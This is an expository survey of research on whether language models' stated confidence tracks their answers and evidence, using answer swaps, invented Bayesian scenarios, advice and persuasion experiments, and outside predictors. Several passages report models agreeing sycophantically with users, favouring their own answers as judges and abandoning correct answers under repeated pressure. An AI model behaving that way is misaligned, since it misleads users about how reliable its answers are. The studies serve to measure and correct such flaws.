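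A side experiment is more informative about the models' confidence before training. When Seo, Lim and Kim trained Gemma with only the answer-preserving penalty, its Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.256. Adding the difference penalty improved the score to 0.167, even though neither penalty specified which answer should get more confidence. The small differences already in Gemma's confidence were probably in the right direction, and the training made them larger.

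### Truth and spelling

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026, first titled *Asking Is Not Enough*), Kim and Kang tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They began the model's reply with a guess they had chosen and let the model write only the probability. The prompt didn't attribute the guess to anyone else. As a check, they also began replies with the model's own answer, and 97% of its confidence figures stayed exactly the same.

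Stated confidence averaged 0.82 for correct answers, 0.76 for plausible wrong answers, and only 0.18 when the supplied guess was the reference answer to a different question. So these models' stated confidence does depend on the answer, at least when it is the wrong kind of answer for the question. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Kim and Kang mostly used the mismatched answers on easier questions.

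The models were much worse at telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. On the same question, the reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%.

The small gap is partly expected, because the models answered only about 24% of these questions correctly, and a model that can't answer a question is unlikely to be much more confident in the right answer than in a wrong one. On the questions that a model got wrong, the gap was 0.036. Kim and Kang's figures imply a gap of about 0.11 on the rest, most of which the model had answered correctly. That is still very small for questions the model could apparently answer. Confidence near 0.8 in both right and wrong answers is also far too high for questions this hard.

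The form of an answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models put 0.114 more confidence in the main form than in the first listed alternative. The difference ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B, and disappeared when the two forms were the same string. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer, the models put 0.019 less confidence in it than in another model's wrong answer.

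Xia and colleagues, by contrast, measured near-perfect stability across equivalent answers, but those answers all came from the model's own samples, so the wording was probably familiar. In Kim and Kang's data, the main form matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time and the alternative only 18%. A swap test therefore needs several spellings of both the right and the wrong answer, or the evaluator may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of truth.

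In their main experiment, Kim and Kang found an even larger effect of context on token probability. They kept each model's answer fixed and changed the text in front of it. The answer's token probability averaged 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 in the prompt where the model had originally written it. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The change of context reversed which of the two signals ranked answers better in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, clearly enough to rule out chance in eight. To compare how the two signals respond to a swapped answer, an evaluator has to measure both in the same prompt.

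### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Kim and Kang also found that when a model got a question wrong, its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than its confidence in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as its confidence in the correct one.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They put each of the four options of an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. Six open models then rated their confidence in it. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 18 percentage points on average when the models wrote a percentage and by 27 points when they chose a phrase. The token probability of "true" was 16 points higher.

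The gap varied widely between models. When models stated their confidence as percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under two for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, it was 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. The effect also appeared when the questions didn't list answer options, and it would have been in the opposite direction if sycophancy were the main cause.

Crediting the answer to the user also improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a practical remedy. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will tend to improve its calibration. In both conditions, the average confidences for the four options still added up to more than 100%.

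The two prompts differ in wording as well as speaker. In requests for a percentage or a phrase, the assistant version uses "your answer" and the user version uses "the answer". Some of the gap may come from this wording rather than the answer's place in the conversation. Testing all four combinations of place and wording would separate the two effects.

A model may also have good reason to trust an answer it seems to have chosen. The six models get about 73% of these questions right on average, so a model that took the assistant's turn as a record of its own choice, and considered nothing else, could reasonably state 73% confidence in whichever option appeared there. Its figures would total 292% over four separate conversations, and the measured totals ranged from about 198% to 315%. Its mistake would be trusting a record that the researchers had forged, but its stated confidence would still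 take no account of what the option says.

### Three readings of a lean towards one's own answer

A model might put more confidence in its own answer because of *authorship*, meaning that it rates an answer higher when the answer is credited to it. The reason might instead be *agreement*, where the same information that led it to write "California" also leads it to rate "California" highly. Or the reason might be familiar *wording*, since a model tends to write strings to which it assigns high probability.

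The difference matters because agreement with the model's own belief is a form of grounding. A model that mistakenly believes California renewed the licence should be more confident in "California" than in "Oregon". Its figure is wrong about the world but reflects the model's own state. Familiar wording doesn't justify higher confidence, and authorship justifies it only when the model actually wrote the answer.

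Each reading predicts a change under a different control:

| Control | Authorship | Agreement | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, credited to a different author | Changes | Same | Same |
| Same author and meaning, less familiar wording | Same | Same | Changes |
| Same author and equally familiar wording, but an answer the model wouldn't choose | Same | Changes | Same |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the control for authorship, apart from the change to "your answer". They gave the models the same options in both conditions, so neither agreement nor familiar wording can explain the gap by itself.

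Other studies of the same control find a smaller effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed 40 model versions identical answers credited to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. On a 1-to-7 reliability scale, answers credited to the model scored only 0.105 points higher than those credited to another model. In a separate task, the models corrected every wrong answer under either label. This suggests little bias toward their own answers, though the errors may have been too obvious for the task to reveal one.

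Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, varied the real author as well as the credited one. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, so no model's writing style could give it away. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7:

| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
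|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.4 points, and the real author had almost no effect. However, Chae and colleagues had paired sets that the judge scored alike without labels, which removes most of the effect that real authorship could have had. Story ideas also have no correct answer, so a label may influence their scores more than it would influence the answer to a factual question.

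Authorship can't easily explain the 0.044 lean that Kim and Kang found, because their prompts presented every answer in the same way and named no author. They suggest that the lean may reflect agreement, and one of their comparisons supports this. When a model had answered correctly, its confidence in its own answer was only 0.005 away from its confidence in a differently worded reference answer. If the models preferred their own wording, that gap should have been larger. But the large effect of alternative spellings shows that unusual wording lowers confidence, so wording may still explain part of the lean. To rule this out, an evaluator could rewrite both wrong answers in equally unfamiliar words and check whether the model still prefers its own.

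Studies of models as judges have tried to control for wording statistically. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own work on coding tasks when the comparison covered only the text they found most predictable, but the preference almost vanished on health questions. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that judges favoured their own answers more when they identified them as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. That correlation doesn't separate authorship from agreement, since a model may well identify whichever answer it agrees with as its own.

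A supplied answer can also change the model's own answer, which would spoil any of these comparisons. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. Further requests to reconsider corrected two of them, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Plausible wrong answers from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones. So if a model puts 0.8 on a wrong answer in a swap test, the evaluator should ask it the question again in the same conversation. If it now gives the supplied answer, the 0.8 may reflect how persuasive that answer was rather than how confident the model was before seeing it.

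## Removing, weakening and reversing the evidence

Swapping the rated answer tests whether a model's stated confidence depends on what the answer says, but not whether it depends on the evidence for that answer. An evaluator can test for dependence on evidence by keeping the answer fixed and changing the evidence.

### A case with a known answer

Suppose half the bridges in a district need repair and every bridge has a sensor. The sensor sounds an alarm on 80% of the bridges that need repair and on 20% of those that don't. An alarm is therefore four times as likely on a bridge that needs repair, and this number is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, it multiplies the odds:

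odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 1 and become 4 to 1 when the alarm sounds, which is a probability of 80%. Other versions of the evidence have other correct figures:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Correct confidence in repair |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 4 | 80% |
| Removed: no reading | 1 | 50% |
| Weakened: the alarm also sounds on 50% of bridges that don't need repair | 1.6 | 62% |
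| Reversed: the sensor stays silent | 1/4 | 20% |
| A second, independent sensor also sounds | 16 | 94% |
| The report includes the first reading twice | 4 | 80% |

A model that only matches the look of the text would stay near 80% throughout, because every version is still a short report about a bridge and its sensor.

### Crossing content with surface

The silent sensor is a weak test on its own. A model could lower its confidence merely because "silent" is a less worrying word than "alarm". A better test reverses the evidence by swapping the two percentages, so that the alarm sounds on 20% of the bridges that need repair and 80% of those that don't. The report then has the same words and numbers, and the alarm still sounds, but the correct confidence is 20%.

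The evaluator can cross this change of content with a change of surface, such as length, tone, vocabulary or signs of authority. Suppose one report is a two-line note and another is a page of formal prose on a ministry's letterhead. Two imaginary models, G and H, might respond like this:

| Version | Correct | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, original percentages | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Official report, original percentages | 80% | 90% | 85% |
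| Note, swapped percentages | 20% | 80% | 45% |
| Official report, swapped percentages | 20% | 90% | 55% |

Two differences summarise the results:

content effect = average with original percentages − average with swapped percentages

surface effect = average for official reports − average for notes

The correct effects are 60 points for content and 0 for surface. Model G's effects are 0 for content and 10 for surface, so its confidence is entirely imitated. Model H's are 30 and 10, so it responds to the content half as much as it should, and the letterhead still adds 10 points.

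Signs of authority are often evidence themselves, since a ministry's report may well be more reliable than an anonymous note. The evaluator therefore has to give the sensor's error rates in every version and make clear that the reading is accurate, so that the letterhead provides no further evidence.

### Why the facts should be invented

The bridge doesn't exist, so a model can't have learned about it in training. Results are much harder to interpret when the facts are real. If a model has learned the capital of Australia, its confidence should stay near 100% when an evaluator removes an encyclopedia article from the prompt. Even misleading evidence should barely lower it. A model that starts at odds of 99 to 1 and reads something with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should end at about 25 to 1, or 96%. If confidence hardly moves, the model might have ignored the evidence, or it might already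 have had good reason to be sure.

This problem affects Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school arithmetic. Each question came with a supporting passage, which the researchers then cut in half, contradicted or replaced with a passage for another question. Some of GPT-4o's results were:

| Evidence | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: accuracy |
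|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% | 92.4% | 24% |
| Original | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97% |
| About half removed | 94.8% | 82% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| Unrelated | 86.1% | 70% | 89.0% | 19.5% |

Conflicting evidence had no significant effect on confidence overall. Only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly (p = 0.003), by four to five points on each set of questions. On trivia, where GPT-4o was right 94% of the time without a passage, a small drop is reasonable. Prior knowledge doesn't justify the arithmetic results, though. The original explanation raised accuracy by 73 points but confidence by only seven, mostly because the model was already stating 92% confidence when it got three quarters of the answers wrong.

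Unrelated passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence about as much as conflicting ones did. On science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence fell from 85% to 71% with an unrelated passage, but only to 83% with a conflicting one. Confidence seems to depend on whether the passage fits the question, although part of GPT-3.5's drop was warranted because its accuracy also fell further with unrelated passages.

Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the evidence seemed while keeping the correct answer in it. Stated confidence was higher when the evidence seemed more reliable (p = 0.015). But accuracy was higher with an anonymous source than with a reputable one, and higher with less detail than with more.

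Another weakness of the study is that the models rated whichever answer they gave after reading the passage. If a false passage persuades a model to change its answer, high confidence in the new answer may be a reasonable response to the passage. GPT-3.5's confidence on arithmetic rose from 74% to 93% when it was given conflicting evidence, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking for the probability of the same claim every time.

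### Stories that settle the question or leave it open

With invented stories, a model can't rely on prior knowledge. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, a typical story has a stamp hidden in one of three cases. The story has two versions that look almost the same and differ by a single premise. One version rules out two cases, which settles where the stamp is, while the other rules out only one, leaving two possible locations.

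Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently expressed certainty when the story settled the question. On the 300 stories that left it open, the share of replies that were wrongly certain depended on the format:

| How the model could express uncertainty | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| Saying "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

Only a score of 5 counted as certain, so the 80% isn't the result of strict marking. When the premise was missing, the model's words usually changed in the right way, so the model had used the evidence but its score didn't reflect this. Anyone who collected only the scores would have concluded that the model ignored the premise. A later section covers the paper's search for the cause in the model's internal features.

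An ambiguity in the prompt may inflate the 80%. The prompt asked for confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question", but the reply began with the score and never gave an answer. A model that took the answer to be "it's impossible to tell" could reasonably be certain of that. Asking for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case would remove the ambiguity, since the correct figure would be 50%.

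Missing information is also a problem outside such puzzles. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani and colleagues (2026) report overconfidence when clinical information is missing. They recommend evaluations that account for uncertainty before hospitals use these models.

### Direction and size

Current models mostly move their stated confidence in the right direction when the evidence changes, which is the easier part. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) pairs each short scene with a claim, a sentence that makes the claim more likely, and a sentence that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The models gave a probability after each sentence, in a separate conversation each time.

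Across 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, probabilities moved in the right direction (up after a supporting sentence, down after an opposing one) by 16 to 29 points on average. The starting probability cancels out of this measure, so probabilities were 32 to 58 points higher after a supporting sentence than after an opposing one. A model whose answers didn't depend on the new sentence could not have produced that gap.

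Jhang also varied the wording, which comes close to the two-by-two design. Each sentence appeared either as something the reader had learned or as something that "someone said". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Some reduction is reasonable, because an unnamed speaker may be wrong. But in seven configurations the models also moved in the wrong direction more often with the second wording, which giving the evidence less weight wouldn't cause. The scenes have no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the movements were the right size.

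In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) could test size because they had the outcomes of real experiments. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model first gave a probability without any evidence, then revised it as the researchers showed it up to 16 results from related experiments. The first probability reflects what the model learned in training, so the researchers could separate that from the effect of the evidence.

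Every model moved up after supporting results, down after opposing ones and little after inconclusive ones. To check the size, Igoe and colleagues compared each movement with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true:

justified change in log-odds = β × stated change in log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and β is 1 if the movements are the right size on average. β was below 1 for every model, so they all overreacted. For Qwen3-30B without a reasoning step, it was 0.13. When that model moved from 50% to 80%, as if it had seen an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 4, the outcomes justified a move to only about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always said 50%.

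The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3 to predict the outcomes. The version with the best Brier score and AUROC had a β of only 0.41, while another with slightly worse scores reached 0.89. So the usual scores didn't identify the model whose confidence responded best to evidence. Igoe and colleagues also checked whether a supporting and an opposing result together had the same effect as their separate effects combined. For the untrained Qwen3, the two differed by a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. For two of the trained versions, the factor was below 1.3.

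Models don't overreact to all evidence. According to Jhang, EvolveCast, a 2025 study of how models revise forecasts after reading news, concluded that the revisions tend to be too small. EvolveCast didn't directly compare the size of models' revisions with the size of human forecasters' revisions, so this is weaker evidence than a measured β. Still, if models react too much to laboratory results and too little to news, a general instruction to react less would be a poor remedy.

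### How much evidence a figure stands for

Two people can both give a coin a 50% chance of heads when one has seen two tosses and the other 40. The next toss should affect them differently. Starting from no knowledge of the coin, an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One more head raises the first person's estimate from 50% to 60% and the second's from 50% to 51%. An evaluator can therefore test whether a model's stated confidence depends on the evidence behind it by adding new evidence and measuring how far the confidence moves.

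Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did this with nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. These contain the same relevant evidence with a different surface. Then they added the same 16 tosses to both and calculated how many tosses the model's earlier estimate was worth:

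weight = m · a / S

where m is the number of new tosses, a measures how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and S how strongly it depends on the new. For an ideal observer, the weight of 64 tosses is 64. For the nine models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out and from 9 to 151 when they were summarised, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

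Such errors can be large. Suppose half of the old tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are heads. The correct estimate is 55%. Giving the old tosses a weight of 9 would produce an estimate of 65%, and giving them a weight of 151 would produce 52%.

How the earlier evidence was presented mattered even when the starting estimates agreed. Li and colleagues ran six models themselves. In four of them, the same 16 tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the written-out record. In a fifth, the tosses moved it 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In the sixth, the estimate moved equally in both cases.

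A reasoning step largely fixed the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts and added the new ones before answering, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms of the evidence. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 for both, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. The reasoning models followed their written counts even when they had miscounted, so their estimates were grounded in the evidence through the text they had just written.

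### Advice from others

Advice is convenient evidence because the evaluator can state how reliable the adviser is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; revised version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave the models the choice of another, fictitious language model, along with its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They took confidence from token probabilities and compared it with an ideal observer's.

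That comparison is necessary because equally strong evidence for and against a claim shouldn't always move a model's confidence by the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model is 75% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56%, a drop of 19 points. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 87.5%, a gain of only 12.5. So a model isn't necessarily biased if criticism moves it further than agreement does.

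The models gave opposing advice too much weight by this standard. They were also biased in favour of their first choice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it. Seeing its own answer again gave the model no new information about the city, so something other than evidence caused the difference. The two biases have opposite effects, which helps explain why a model can seem stubborn in one conversation and too easily swayed in another.

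Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models also give their own prior view too little weight when a tool or user proposes an answer. They describe the result as

odds after = (odds before)^b × effect of the proposed answer

For an ideal observer, b is 1. On arithmetic problems, models had a b between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model is 90% sure of its answer and receives evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, its confidence should fall to 69%. With b = 0.4, it falls to 38% and the model changes its answer. In some logic tasks, models adopted a proposed answer 93% to 100% of the time after correctly rejecting it in a separate check.

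Both studies measured answer probabilities, so their results may not carry over to stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, whereas stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to that answer.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities models stated when given the same evidence with no opinion attached, with an unnamed person's opinion, or with the user's own. An opinion can be evidence, so the unnamed person's opinion serves as a control. If the stated probability shifts further when the opinion is the user's, that is a sign of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. They found such shifts across several models and three tasks, including moral judgments and predictions of how a conversation would end.

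These tasks often have no agreed answer, so the researchers calculated the correct update from the model's own figures. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bridge needs repair, and says an alarm has an 80% chance of sounding if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Once the alarm sounds, the model should give an 80% probability that the bridge needs repair. In most models that already updated too much, sycophancy significantly increased the error. This check has the same weakness as other tests of coherence, because a model can pass it with four figures that all come from habit if they are consistent.

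### Persuasion over several rounds

A persuader can add pressure without adding evidence. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes/no questions and then argued for the wrong answer over four rounds, using repetition, logical arguments, appeals to credibility or appeals to emotion. In one condition, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

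When the model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell each round until the change. When it kept the same answer throughout, its confidence stayed high. Answers with lower initial confidence were also more likely to change. A fixed habit of writing 4 or 5 would not have produced these patterns, so the ratings carried some information about the model's own state.

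It is unclear whether the confidence ratings followed evidence. The arguments were false, and repeating a claim adds no new evidence. Huang and colleagues grouped the ratings by when the answer flipped, not by type of argument, so their results don't show whether repetition lowered confidence as much as a new argument did. Comparing the two would be a fairly easy way to separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of pressure.

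Asking models for their confidence also made them less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more resistant. An evaluator studying how confidence changes over a conversation should therefore include a condition in which the model is never asked for its confidence.

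### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and insert them into the prompt before the model answers. These documents can be irrelevant, contradict each other or copy the same mistake, so they need the same tests as the sensor reports.

In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of that time two web passages with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then measured how surface changes to the passages affected the models' answers. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or made a passage less persuasive. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question made it substantially more persuasive, although the line contained no evidence. The models' own ratings of how convincing each passage was had little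 relation to which passages swayed them.

Work on stated confidence with retrieved passages tends to use the standard scores. *NOVA* (2026), which aims to calibrate stated confidence when some of the passages are unhelpful, is evaluated by ECE and AUROC. A model could improve on both by learning that its answers are usually worse when the passages look messy. To show that confidence depends on the passages' content, an evaluator would have to reverse a passage's content while keeping the passage just as messy.

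### Rules that mimic good updating

A very crude rule can pass the simplest of these tests. Suppose a model starts at 50%, adds 30 points for anything that sounds like support and subtracts 30 for anything that sounds like opposition. It gets the correct 50%, 80% and 20% in the bridge example, and its direction is right every time. But it would reach 110% after a second alarm. It also fails when the share of bridges that need repair changes:

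| Bridges that need repair | Correct confidence after the alarm | Crude rule applied to that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 120% |

Changing confidence in the right direction is therefore weak evidence of grounding. Changing it by the right amount is much stronger evidence if the evaluator varies both the starting odds and the strength of the evidence, because the model then has to combine them properly. The set should also include text that looks like evidence but isn't, such as an alarm that sounds on 80% of all bridges, whether or not they need repair. This alarm should leave confidence at the starting 50%, but a model that reacts to evidence-like text will go higher.

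Even a model that passes all these tests may only have learned from textbook problems to find the percentages and multiply the odds. That is a good way to weigh evidence on such problems, and the resulting confidence is grounded. But it won't help with evidence that comes without error rates, such as an inspector's description of rust. Potash's results point to this limitation, since the models were least coherent when the evidence was given only in words.

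Igoe and colleagues ran a similar test, training a model on two areas of biology and evaluating it on a third. Its calibration carried over to the new area, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Half the hypotheses in every area were true, so the model may have stayed calibrated just by keeping its probabilities in a sensible range, without having learned which evidence mattered in the new area.

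## Comparing the model with an outside predictor

A model can base its stated confidence on the evidence in its prompt, which another model could also weigh. Its confidence can also depend on its own internal state, such as whether it recalled a fact, which another model can't determine from the prompt. To test for this privileged access, an evaluator gives a second model the same question, sometimes with the first model's answer, and asks it to predict whether the first model was right. If the second model predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, the first model's confidence need not depend on information that only it has.

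Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to define introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. On their account, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

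### What a tie can mean

If the outsider does as well as the model, the model's confidence could still be grounded. Model A's 80% for the bridge depends on the corrosion readings, and an outsider with the same inspection report should also arrive at about 80%. An outsider can match Model B's habitual 80% just as easily.

| What the stated confidence depends on | Is it grounded? | Can an outsider match it? |
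|---|---|---|
| A habit of sounding sure | No | Yes |
| The type of question | Only when comparing types | Yes, with a record of past answers |
| Evidence in the prompt | Yes | Yes, if it weighs evidence equally well |
| Whether the model recalled the fact | Yes | Only through clues in the answer |

The comparison therefore tests self-knowledge. If the model outperforms every capable outside predictor, it probably has information they lack. A tie is compatible with every row, but with the last row only if the answer's wording reveals the model's state.

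An evaluator can learn more by hiding evidence from the outside predictor. Suppose the evaluator assigns the corrosion readings at random, so that they can't be inferred from the rest of the report, and trains two predictors of the figure a model will state. One is trained on the whole report and the other on the report with the readings blanked out. The two predict Model B's figure equally well, but the one without the readings does worse on Model A, because Model A's figure depends on them. The evaluator would still have to check that the figure moves in the right direction when the readings change.

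### What the question gives away

Seo and colleagues used a very weak outside model, a small text encoder, yet it predicted many of Llama-3-8B's errors. They attribute this to *question-side shortcuts*, which are features of a question that predict whether a model will get it right but carry no information about the model's state. These include the question's subject and type, as well as faults in the answer key. If a dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

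Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's activations. The difference varies with the dataset. On HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, removing the two-option questions cut the encoder's AUROC from about 0.7 to 0.55 but the probe's only from 0.81 to 0.73, which widened the difference to 0.18. On ParaRel, the difference for a 70-billion-parameter Llama was only 0.03 even though its probe reached 0.90, so a probe's high score can come almost entirely from the questions.

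Much of the signal comes from which people and things a question mentions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns before giving them to a model. On three sets of factual questions, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. On school arithmetic, the probes fell to chance, since you can't tell how hard a calculation is from a phrase like "savings account".

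Subtracting the encoder's score probably overstates how much information is private to the model, because the encoder may not detect that a question is about an obscure person, but a better-informed outsider would.

### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used much stronger outside predictors. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, using roughly 10,000 past answers marked right or wrong. Each model's prediction was the probability it assigned to the token "yes" when asked whether the answer was, or would be, correct.

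| Predictor and target | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on Llama | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
| Qwen on Llama | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| Qwen on Qwen | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.763 |
| Llama on Qwen | 0.844 | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.732 |

When Qwen could see Llama's answers, it predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. Qwen could use that knowledge to judge Llama's answers without information about how Llama produced them.

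Hiding the answers removes most of this advantage, and the two models then did about equally well. The accuracy figures are not very informative here, because a predictor that always said "right" would score about the same. The AUROC figures allow a better comparison. Averaging each model's lead over the outsider cancels any difference in general skill, provided that it is the same for both targets:

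self-advantage = ½ [(0.763 − 0.732) + (0.747 − 0.753)] ≈ 0.01

With the answers shown, the same calculation gives about −0.02. Neither figure suggests much private knowledge.

Training could have taught the models to rely on the questions and neglect a private signal, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five. It predicted Mistral 7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for Mistral's predictions of its own correctness.

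A record of past answers helped a predictor more than being the model it was predicting. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when they trained it only on its own record. In a version that saw just the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned evidently applied to any model.

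### Questions on which the models disagree

Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes a tie between the target and an outside predictor harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose an outside model can perfectly predict its own correctness but has no information about the target. If it uses the same predictions for the target, it will be right on about 80% of factual questions, and it might tie with a target that has real self-knowledge.

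Ashuach and colleagues describe a *hidden state* h, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its subject and the people it mentions. The private part holds information specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. To separate them, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model's answer was correct, using either its own hidden states or another model's. They then compared the probes on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. The outsider in the example would be wrong on all of these questions.

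The probes were trained on all the questions, and the disagreements were used only for testing. In a disagreement, either the target or the outsider is right, but not both. A probe trained only on disagreements could therefore learn to detect whether the outsider is right and predict the opposite for the target. It would seem to have access to the target when it had none.

The main experiment used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, the model's own probe had no consistent advantage. On the disagreements, it beat the best outside probe for every model on all three factual datasets, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.525, for example, would close 5% of the gap. The model's own probe had no advantage on mathematics. That makes sense if a problem's difficulty lies mostly in its structure, which is available to any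 model, while recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has learned.

The advantage on factual questions is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the significant gains in AUROC were 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. Their figures imply that the models' own probes scored about 0.48 to 0.57 on these questions, close to guessing. In the best layers, the gain reached 0.08.

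The design may also exaggerate the target's private knowledge by putting the outsider at a disadvantage. When the models disagree, any private signal the outsider has about its own success is misleading about the target's, so the outside probe can do badly even if the target's state contains nothing private. The consistent advantage still suggests that some of these models have private signals, since otherwise nothing would mislead the outside probes in this way, but the size of the advantage doesn't measure how much private information the target has.

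These probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer or a confidence figure. The model could use a private signal present at that point when it later states its confidence, but it might not.

### Reports about temperature

Song and colleagues tested whether models can directly report something about themselves. In an earlier study, Comşa and Shanahan had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct report as a modest form of introspection if the temperature had helped cause it.

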